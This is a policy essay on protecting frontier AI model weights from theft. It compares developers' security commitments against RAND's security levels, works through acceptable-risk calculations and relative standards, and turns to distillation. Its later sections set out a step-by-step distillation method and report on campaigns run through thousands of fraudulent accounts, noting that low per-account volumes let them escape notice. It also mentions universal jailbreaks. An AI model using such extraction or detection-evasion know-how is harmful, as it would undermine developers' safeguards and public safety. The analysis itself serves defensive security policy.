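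Even rare publication matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a syndicate or insider has a 10% chance each year of stealing the weights under SL2+ and a 2% chance under SL3. If one theft in twenty ends in publication, and publication causes $50 billion of expected harm, moving to SL3 would cut the yearly chance of publication from 0.5% to 0.1%, which is worth $200 million a year to the public. If only one theft in 200 ended in publication, the move would be worth $20 million a year. The right security level can therefore depend on how often thefts lead to publication, and there have been far too few thefts to estimate that.

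Google's extra measures partly close the gap, because they target insiders and well-resourced criminals, the thieves most likely to publish the weights. Google seems to have strengthened this part of its policy. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, criticised an earlier version in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo pointed out that SL2 would not stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders. SL2+ answers some of that criticism, but an outsider cannot easily judge how much, because Google lists measures that the level may include and sets no minimum.

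Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Its ASL-3 protections apply to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company narrowed the security part of those protections in May 2025. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers the protections had to stop. The change excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

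Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safeguards, than through theft. Relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so they added little to the risk.

This reasoning counts a dishonest employee as one extra user. But if the employee posts the weights online, many people can use them, which is what Anthropic feared. The company may well be right that a jailbreak is more likely. But it can fix a jailbreak on its own servers and can do nothing about published weights, so a leak could still account for much of the expected harm. A company protecting a commercial secret would probably include sophisticated insiders on its list of attackers, because a well-placed employee is an obvious way for a rival to get the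 secret.

Google's premise that weak groups cannot steal weights may also become less true. RAND defines its classes of attacker by people, time and money, and a model that is good at hacking reduces the need for all three. Nevo expects AI to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. The three researchers who reached OpenAI's code in July 2026 had help from an Anthropic model, but they were security professionals, so their success doesn't show that amateurs can now do the work of a syndicate. Still, it suggests that developers who rely on their attackers being weak should recheck that assumption whenever a better hacking model appears, including one of their own.

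### Anthropic's exception for rivals

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, has two columns of precautions. One lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. RAND's SL4 appears only in the industry column.

For models that help people with basic training make known kinds of weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against opportunistic theft, for example by centrally controlling third-party applications and software updates. Here it focuses on individuals and fairly small teams, much as Google does. Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

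A higher threshold covers models that could replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists and so help a team develop a new weapon, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Such a team would need the model for expertise it lacks, but could afford to hire good hackers. The people who need the weights are now largely people who could steal them, so Anthropic raises its recommendation to roughly SL4. Google has no equivalent, because its weapons threshold concerns people with low to medium resources. The two companies recommend different security levels mainly because they have different users in mind.

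Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 for models that automate AI research. A model would cross this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically, probably because AI was doing the research. Insiders again count as attackers at this threshold, and Anthropic says developers should be able to show that even employees with the greatest access, up to the chief executive, could not use the model to help cause a catastrophe.

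The company's own plan for such models does not include SL4. Anthropic promises ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and a central record of all critical development work that AI can search for signs of trouble. It says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, because less careful developers might overtake one that paused to meet them. The recommendation therefore shows which attackers Anthropic thinks the industry should stop, but does not guarantee that Anthropic will stop them.

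Anthropic qualifies the recommendation by limiting it to the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime for the industry. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This exemption makes little sense for a company concerned about revenue, because a rival that followed every safety rule could still use a stolen model to take its customers.

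From the public's point of view, the exception is reasonable. If a rival guards a stolen copy well, keeps the safeguards in place and monitors its customers, the theft does little harm to anyone but the developer. A rival outside the regime is dangerous to the public because it might protect the copy badly, remove the safeguards, or hand the weights to a government that wants them for an attack.

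However, the exception might save less money than it appears to. The strongest attacker outside the regime determines how much security is needed, so removing weaker attackers from the list doesn't lower the requirement. If every American developer joined but Chinese intelligence agencies remained outside, each developer would still need SL4, and a system that can stop an intelligence agency should also stop a competitor's spies. The requirement would fall only if the regime included the states themselves, or at least removed their reasons to steal. The clause therefore supports the case for international agreement more than it reduces costs for companies that cooperate at home.

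It would also be hard to trust a company that stole a rival's weights to follow the regime's rules, because it would already have shown that it was willing to break rules. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough. Without such oversight, a developer would have little basis for excluding its rivals from the attackers it guards against.

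### OpenAI's duties at High and Critical

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) makes fewer distinctions between attackers. It deals with severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, with a High and a Critical threshold for each.

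A model reaches High if, for example, it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, or automates complete cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For self-improvement, it has to be as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. In all three areas, OpenAI requires security controls that meet the same "High standard" while the model is still in development, whereas safeguards against misuse by customers can wait until external release. This makes sense because the weights can be stolen before the model is released.

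Security is the only requirement the framework's main table lists for self-improvement at High. OpenAI explains there that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and that the company needs to have made significant progress on large security investments before a model reaches Critical. It doesn't mention a potential thief as a reason.

A common standard avoids the mistake of assuming that thieves will be weak because users are, but it gives outsiders less to dispute. Google's policy shows which attackers Google expects, so readers can challenge the choice, as Nevo did. Nevo complained that OpenAI made no commitment to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that significantly increased the likelihood of biological or chemical terrorism. OpenAI's framework does list security controls in an appendix, but it presents them as illustrative.

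The Critical thresholds are much higher. A model could reach one by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. For self-improvement, one test is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. As of April 2025 it had not specified them, so it had not stated in the framework which attackers it must be able to resist before resuming development.

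This rule became relevant to OpenAI in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had begun to isolate test environments, restrict access to networks and tools, and strengthen the protection and encryption of weights. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. This was narrower than a halt to all development, though OpenAI's assessment was still preliminary.

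In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August it said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Any new version will need to settle what security is enough at the Critical level. This is especially difficult for a model like Astra, because a thief who took one developer's weights could use them to try to steal another's. OpenAI's list of what such a model might attack includes military systems, industrial systems and OpenAI's infrastructure.

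### What SL3 and SL5 demand

The developers' policies mostly set goals. Two groups have tried to work out what meeting those goals would involve, one for SL3 and the other for SL5.

In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most frontier developers were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have some SL4 measures, while others were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies, so she is well placed to know but has an interest in showing that more remains to be done.

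RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 security controls to protect model weights from organised criminals and insiders. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They address 31 routes of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. A developer should be able to introduce them gradually over six to twelve months.

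At this level, the commercial and public-safety reasons for protecting the weights largely coincide, because organised criminals and disloyal employees threaten the company's revenue and could also let the weights reach people who would do harm. A year's work is a serious commitment for a company racing its competitors, but it does not require a new kind of data centre. If a developer already has good commercial reasons to reach SL3, a safety policy that requires only SL2+ for dangerous models sets a lower standard than those reasons justify.

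*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, assumes an attacker in RAND's highest class, OC5. It has 43 controls in ten families, fewer than RAND's because it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised hardware. An SL5 system would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

Thiergart and colleagues expect their draft to be used mainly in a laboratory close to fully automated AI research. Google and Anthropic both recommend SL4 for this kind of model, so Thiergart and colleagues plan for a stronger attacker than either company does. Their choice seems to fit the danger better. Anthropic wants protection even against teams backed by top-tier states, but RAND's SL4 should stop only those states' standard operations, and not all of them. A model that could do AI research by itself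 would probably be among those states' few highest priorities, and SL5 is meant to protect such targets.

The best argument for SL4 is that developers who required SL5 before continuing their work might have to stop for years, since RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. This is a reason to accept SL4 for now, but it doesn't show that SL4 would be enough.

Thiergart and colleagues would put the developer's research on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, separate "weight enclaves" would hold every system that works directly with the weights. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and staff could run code there only after it had been tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would make it hard to remove the weights even if every other protection failed. At one megabit per second (an invented figure), a two-terabyte file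 would take about six months to get out.

The same limit would also hinder the developer. Large transfers between enclaves would have to be made on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several sites might become infeasible. The rooms would generally have no windows or wireless devices and would be shielded to keep electromagnetic signals from escaping. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances could enter without an escort, and two of them would always have to be present.

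The draft calls for AI processors that don't exist yet, which would protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues say current commercial processors fall short and makers need years to add such features. They also leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough to keep out a state's agents, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against such a state.

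The network is for developing and training models and for using them inside the company, not for serving customers. Thiergart asked in her talk whether a developer could keep running models at all under SL5. A company that earns its money from subscriptions would find it very hard to accept keeping its best model off the internet, because it might lose more that way than if the model were stolen.

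Thiergart and colleagues expect this calculation to change. They argue that as models take over research, more of a frontier model's economic value will come from its work inside the laboratory and less from serving it to customers. The owner would then lose more from a theft and less from disconnecting the model. A purely commercial owner might begin to want SL5, which would mean planning for attacks by the same states that the public has reason to fear.

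Until then, the task force wants to keep the option open. It aims to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could put it into operation within six months of deciding to. The lead time matters because a developer that discovered a dangerous ability only after training would have to protect the weights at a lower level for those six months, or move them to a site that was already secure.

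### A national programme

Nevo doubts that companies will reach SL5 without the government, because they face competitive pressure and because some of the harm from weak security would fall on others. As an example of such harm, he imagines a foreign state planting a hidden flaw in an American AI system for use in a future war. The flaw would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime.

He proposes a two- to three-year national effort, with the White House coordinating defence, intelligence and science agencies. The government would pay for research into secure hardware, give companies better tools for finding flaws in their software, and develop faster ways to screen staff. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems using the methods of a capable state. The companies would have to repair the critical weaknesses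 these attacks exposed.

Nevo also wants the government to build secure data centres. Small pilot sites would come first, with enough capacity to run models but not to train large ones. They could provide emergency storage for a model that turned out to be critical only after training, which would help with the six-month gap. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own and operate them through partnerships with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

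Existing government methods may not suit the industry. Thiergart shares Brundage's concerns about staff who are not US citizens and about dividing research into compartments. She adds that American security clearances take too long, and that few leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. She suggests adapting government methods where possible and rewarding companies that reach SL4 or SL5, perhaps with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations.

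Like the task force, Nevo presents SL5 as an option to prepare. He argues that developing the tools does not itself slow AI progress, since nobody has to use all of them immediately. But research would still slow once a developer had to move it under SL5 protections. Nevo leaves open whether the government should require that move, pay for it or rely on companies to volunteer. If it is voluntary, a company that fears its rivals more than foreign intelligence agencies has little reason to do it.

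A government responsible for protecting the weights would also have its own list of attackers. Nevo wants to secure "America's strategic AI assets", and a state protecting a national lead would count a foreign developer as a threat even if that developer handled its models with great care. Under Anthropic's exception, the same developer would no longer count as a threat once it had joined a credible safety regime.

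## How much risk of theft is acceptable?

No amount of security eliminates the risk of theft, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept. The owner can reasonably decide this for a commercial secret, but less reasonably when a theft could kill outsiders. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power set numerical limits for such dangers. AI developers still choose their own limits, and some now base them partly on what their rivals do.

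### The company's own tolerance

Ordinary cybersecurity practice treats the tolerable level of risk as a business decision. The best-known American guide is the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised in 2024. Under it, an organisation's leaders state their risk appetite, meaning the kinds and amounts of risk they will take in pursuit of their goals. They also state a risk tolerance, which sets more specific limits based on that appetite. A developer might decide, for example, to tolerate a 2% chance each year of having its weights stolen. NIST wants leaders to consider what outside stakeholders expect, but it lets the leaders set the limits.

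One established way to set the limit is by "risk bearing capacity". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes this as the amount of risk an organisation can take without jeopardising its stability or long-term goals. The method suits a commercial secret, but it gives odd results when other people's lives are at stake, because a company can lose no more than its own existence. If a theft leading to 1,000 deaths would ruin the company, the method treats one leading to 100,000 deaths as no worse.

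NIST's guidance for US federal agencies gives more weight to harm to other people. Under FIPS 199, a standard from 2004, agencies rate their information by how much damage a security failure could do to their operations, assets or individuals. The rating is low for limited damage, moderate for serious damage, and high for severe or catastrophic damage, which includes deaths. NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment, Special Publication 800-30, adds harm to other organisations and the nation. An agency that held the weights of a model useful for building weapons would presumably have to rate them high.

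These documents show that standard cybersecurity guidance can account for external harm, but they don't settle how much risk is acceptable. A file gets the same high rating whether its theft could kill three people or three million. Neither document sets a maximum acceptable probability for such a theft, so the agency's leaders decide which risks to accept. The documents also don't bind a private developer that holds its own weights for its own purposes.

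### Limits set for society

Regulators of dangerous industries set limits on the likelihood of harm to the public. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

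Regulators often require risk between two such limits to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must then keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This is stricter than the rule in Gordon and Loeb's model, where spending stops once an extra dollar prevents only a dollar of loss. Under that rule, the best spend for society in the earlier example was $437 million. If a regulator took "grossly" to mean three dollars of cost for every dollar of benefit, spending would rise to about $765 million, and the remaining chance of theft would fall from 0.45% to 0.26%. Critics call the principle vague, and the choice of three dollars rather than ten is indeed arbitrary.

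*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes similar limits for AI, called risk thresholds, on the likelihood and severity of harm. The capability thresholds in developers' policies are less direct, because they describe what a model can do but not how likely anyone is to do harm with it. The proposal covers only harm to society and deliberately excludes the company's own financial, legal and reputational risks.

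A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. It also lets the company measure different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, and spend its security budget where it prevents the most harm.

The main difficulty is estimating the risk. There are few past incidents to learn from, and developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might attack and how. A company that wants to go ahead can exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and would base decisions primarily on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

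*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of 12 companies and found none that expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI's policy gives figures for the deaths and damage that count as severe harm, and xAI, which makes the Grok models, sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept. The study comes from SaferAI, which helped write one of the 12 policies, and its scores involve some judgment, but anyone can check whether a policy states a probability.

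Regulators who set numerical limits on risk disagree widely. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an event killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. For transporting dangerous substances, Britain treats a probability of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. The corresponding Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion.

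Part of the reason may be that few regulators seem to have set their limits by weighing costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Some have looked instead at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving. Neither method is easy to apply to AI, because no other industry offers comparable benefits, and people who choose to drive know roughly what they are risking.

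### From deaths to a permitted chance of theft

A limit on deaths can be turned into a limit on theft. Take the British figures and an attack that kills 1,000 people. Suppose a stolen copy of some model has a 1% chance of leading to an attack of this size that would not have happened otherwise. The 1% is an assumption, because nobody has measured this chance. It covers the whole time the copy remains useful, because a weapon might take several years to build.

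The yearly chance of an attack is the yearly chance of theft multiplied by the chance that a theft leads to an attack. Rearranged, this gives:

Permitted chance of theft = permitted chance of an attack / chance that a theft leads to an attack

The limit of 1 in 10,000 permits a 1% chance of theft a year (0.0001 / 0.01), and the limit of 1 in a million permits a 0.01% chance. The next table repeats the calculation for the Swiss limits and for thefts that are more or less likely to lead to an attack.

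| Yearly limit for an event killing 1,000 people | Permitted yearly chance of theft if 10% of thefts lead to an attack | If 1% do | If 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, unacceptable: 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| British, acceptable: 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Swiss, unacceptable: 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
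| Swiss, acceptable: 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million |

The Swiss limits would in effect forbid anyone to hold such a model. The British limits are more useful for comparing the two chances of theft in the earlier example, treated here as yearly figures. The owner who counted only its own loss stopped at 4.5%. If a theft has a 1% chance of leading to an attack, as assumed earlier, the yearly chance of an attack is about 1 in 2,200, well above what the British limits allow. The 0.45% that was best for society gives about 1 in 22,000, which falls between the two British limits, so the holder would have to reduce the risk further if that was reasonably practicable.

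These figures give one developer the whole limit. A limit for society would have to cover every developer and every route to an attack, including misuse by paying customers. A separate limit for each company would let the total risk grow whenever another company joined the industry. American regulators dealt with a similar problem in rocket launches by replacing separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If five developers shared the British upper limit equally and theft could account for only a quarter of each share, the permitted chance of theft would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000 a year for each developer.

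No record of past thefts could confirm that a developer had met such a limit. If five developers went ten years without a theft, those 50 company-years would show only that each developer's yearly chance of theft was probably below about 6%, and only if nobody had overlooked a theft. Aviation engineers can't wait for a billion flight hours either, so they calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts. This method works less well for security, because an attacker looks for the combination of failures that the engineers left out of their calculations. RAND's security levels don't help much, because they don't include probabilities. SL3 "can likely stop" a crime syndicate, which could mean seven times in ten or 99 in 100.

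The calculation is still useful because it shows what a developer has to believe. A developer that tolerates a 4.5% chance of theft and also accepts the British upper limit must believe that fewer than one theft in 450 would lead to an attack killing 1,000 people. A regulator would learn more by asking for the evidence for that belief than by asking whether the company took security seriously.

### When the yardstick is a rival

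Google's framework recommends a security level for each of its capability thresholds, but a model can fall short of that level if Google judges its existing protection adequate. Google says this could be the case if, for example, the protection matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risks, or if releasing the model openly would do more good than harm. Both exceptions apply even to models that automate AI research, for which Google recommends SL4.

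The first exception relies on marginal risk, the risk that one model or leak adds to what is already available elsewhere. The idea is sound when anyone can download an equally capable model, because stealing Google's then adds little danger to the public. But Google's exception compares how well developers guard their models. A model behind weak security is not yet available to anyone, and a thief may never get it.

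Google's exception also leaves unclear which other models count. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art. Google could likewise apply its exception by matching the best-protected model of similar ability. But the wording would also let it match a badly protected one, so the most careless developer could set the standard for everyone.

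Stelling and colleagues object to relative standards because a developer that lowers its own protection also lowers the baseline for the others. They found that version 3.0 of Google's framework was the first to include a provision for comparing Google's risks with competitors' when deciding on deployment. Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to. This can happen without dishonesty, since two developers with equally poor security can each truthfully say that the other's is no better.

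The total risk can also rise even if every new model passes its comparison. Suppose a new model is acceptable if it adds no more than 10% to the risk from existing models. Ten models that each add the full 10% would raise the total risk to 2.6 times its starting level. Ziosi and colleagues discuss this as a "boiling frog" problem, which is made worse because companies use different baselines. Some compare a model with what people can do unaided, while others compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's.

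The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has defended relative standards by arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker protection. This is true, but the public loses only if the competitors that gain the advantage are more dangerous, and a developer that relies on this argument should have to show that they are.

Google's second exception, for models that would do more good than harm if released openly, justifies weaker security only if the developer then publishes the weights. If the developer keeps them closed because they earn money, the public bears the risk of theft and gets none of the benefits of open release. The thief may also be the only outsider with a copy, whereas open release would have given one to people defending against attacks as well.

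### Anthropic's change of approach

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy aimed to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level in absolute terms. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this implied the company would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. The promise always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended the exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

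Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the implied promise to pause and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that society's concern is the total risk from all developers, and that a careful developer that paused and fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

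Anthropic (2026) gives more practical reasons in its announcement of the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. The federal government had made little progress on AI safety. Some of the strongest protections might also be impossible without collective action, and Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that SL5 was not yet achievable. The company could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

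RAND's judgment was about SL5, but according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic moved SL4 from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. This weakens the point about SL5. SL4 may still be too expensive for one company, but that would need a separate argument.

Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, initially disliked the change but later came to support it. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would probably not have kept. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive protections or a pause. The new policy doesn't lower any protection already in place. Anthropic used to commit to strong future protections, which it could relax if competitors lagged behind. It now commits to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen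 theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The commitments that depend on competitors are in an appendix to the policy. Two concern models that could automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clearly no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as necessary until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
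- If every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary.

Neither commitment applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic changed its policy to prepare for. If every developer adopted the same two commitments, all could remain poorly protected without breaking their word. They could also all be well protected, but each would be waiting for strong evidence of the others' security, and companies don't usually reveal those details. A third commitment partly addresses this. If a competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a model.

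Anthropic does try to account for absolute risk. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risk that remains after its protections, and it promises to acknowledge significant risks even when its own contribution is small. If a comparison with other developers is a major reason for going ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The company must also describe what it knows about its competitors' protections and what it has done to encourage regulation. Google's exception requires none of these steps. These procedures should make it harder for Anthropic to use its rivals as a casual excuse, but the people approving the risk are still part of the company's own governance, whereas in aviation the regulator sets the limit.

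### Five developers

The arguments from Google and Anthropic both suggest that one developer can't achieve much alone. To see how far that is true, suppose five developers each have a 4.5% yearly chance of theft, the level that suited the self-interested owner in the earlier example. Assume that the thefts are independent, that all five models are equally dangerous, and that a second theft adds no further harm.

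If each of the five models independently has a 4.5% chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 21% (1 − 0.955⁵). If one developer reduces its own risk to 0.45%, that chance falls only to about 17%. If all five do so, it falls to about 2%.

| Developers that cut their chance of theft to 0.45% | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 20.6% |
| One | 17.2% |
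| Two | 13.7% |
| Three | 10.0% |
| Four | 6.2% |
| All five | 2.2% |

A developer that pays for much better security by itself therefore leaves the public almost as exposed as before. Still, the first developer to improve reduces the total risk by 3.4 percentage points, about 85% of the 4.0-point reduction it would achieve by improving last. The two figures are close because there is an 83% chance that none of the other four models gets stolen even if their developers don't improve, and in that case only the first developer's security determines whether any model is stolen.

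On these assumptions, Google goes too far when it writes that adopting its protections would be effective for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". If the first theft cost everyone a total of $100 billion, as in the earlier example, a developer acting alone would prevent about $3.4 billion of expected harm by spending an extra $402 million. But only about $40 million of that benefit would go to the developer.

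The best argument against moving first is Anthropic's, that a developer who does so would fall behind. This is persuasive for protections that would stop a developer's work for years, but much less so for those it can introduce gradually while work continues. Anthropic would also lose customers if it fell behind, so an outsider can't tell from the decision alone whether the company was protecting the public or its revenue.

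Google's position looks stronger under different assumptions. Suppose a single thief tries only once each year and always picks the worst-protected developer. The chance of theft then stays at 4.5% until the last of the five improves its security, so the first four developers' spending does not reduce the risk to the public. The result is similar if all five depend on the same software and a flaw in it would expose every developer that hadn't taken further precautions. Criminals looking for an easy target may behave rather like the single thief. An intelligence agency has the resources to attack all five companies at once, which is closer to the original calculation.

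The models may not be equally dangerous either. If one developer is well ahead, a thief who wants the best model has only one target, and poor security at the other four hardly matters. The leader then can't excuse its own weak security by pointing to theirs, and Anthropic's first commitment reflects this. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead, and a lead of a few months could disappear before it finished improving its security.

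The five developers also can't tell whether the total risk is acceptable by comparing themselves with one another. If a theft has a 1% chance of leading to an attack, the British upper limit permits at most a 1% yearly chance of any theft across the industry, even if the entire limit is allotted to theft. At 4.5% each, the five together are at about twenty times that level. If they all cut their chance to 0.45%, each would be as well protected as any of its rivals, but together they would still be at more than twice the limit. To meet it, each would have to reach about 0.2%.

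## Does guarding the weights contain the danger, and for how long?

A developer could meet a very strict limit on theft and still lose control of the abilities that make its model valuable or dangerous. A rival can train a model on the original's answers, or learn the techniques behind it from an employee. Other developers may also reach the same abilities within months without copying anything. Guarding the weights therefore delays the spread of these abilities. The value of the delay depends on how long it lasts and whether people who would use the abilities to do harm can get them another way.

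### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The copier never touches the teacher's weights. It starts with a model of its own and proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It chooses a skill, such as fixing faulty software, and prepares a large number of tasks that call for it.
2. It sends the tasks to the teacher and stores the answers, with as much of the teacher's reasoning as it can get.
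3. It throws out bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, much as developers train any language model.
5. It may then have the student attempt new tasks and the teacher grade the attempts, and adjust the student's weights to make highly graded attempts more likely.

When the student learns to predict the teacher's answers, training reduces the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the student gave to each token the teacher wrote. This value is 2.3 for a token the student gave a 10% chance and 0.7 for one it gave 50%. Over many examples, the student comes to answer similar tasks much as the teacher would, but it may learn little about tasks that nobody sent to the teacher.

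Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum calls unauthorised distillation "adversarial distillation" and warns that measures against it could also discourage legitimate uses.

Security for weights does little to stop outsiders from distilling a model. A billion tokens of text take up about four gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the several terabytes that the weights occupy, and they leave through the service that the developer sells. The cap on outgoing data at SL4 can't block them without blocking customers too. The SL5 design would prevent distillation by outsiders, but only because its network doesn't serve customers.

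### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of querying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

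A larger campaign followed. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, describes a letter that Anthropic sent on 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The figures work out at about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account. A busy programmer might send that many, so a provider that examines one account at a time could easily miss the campaign.

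In September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name the same four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI, and say the six have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

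At least one detail in the warning looks wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Independent researchers found that K3's outputs on some prompts closely resembled the hidden reasoning of American models, but cautioned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*.

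The developers can count suspicious requests in their own logs, so they have fairly strong evidence that someone queried their models on a huge scale. It is much less certain how much the answers contributed to any finished model, because the developers can't see a rival's training runs.

### Copied value and copied danger

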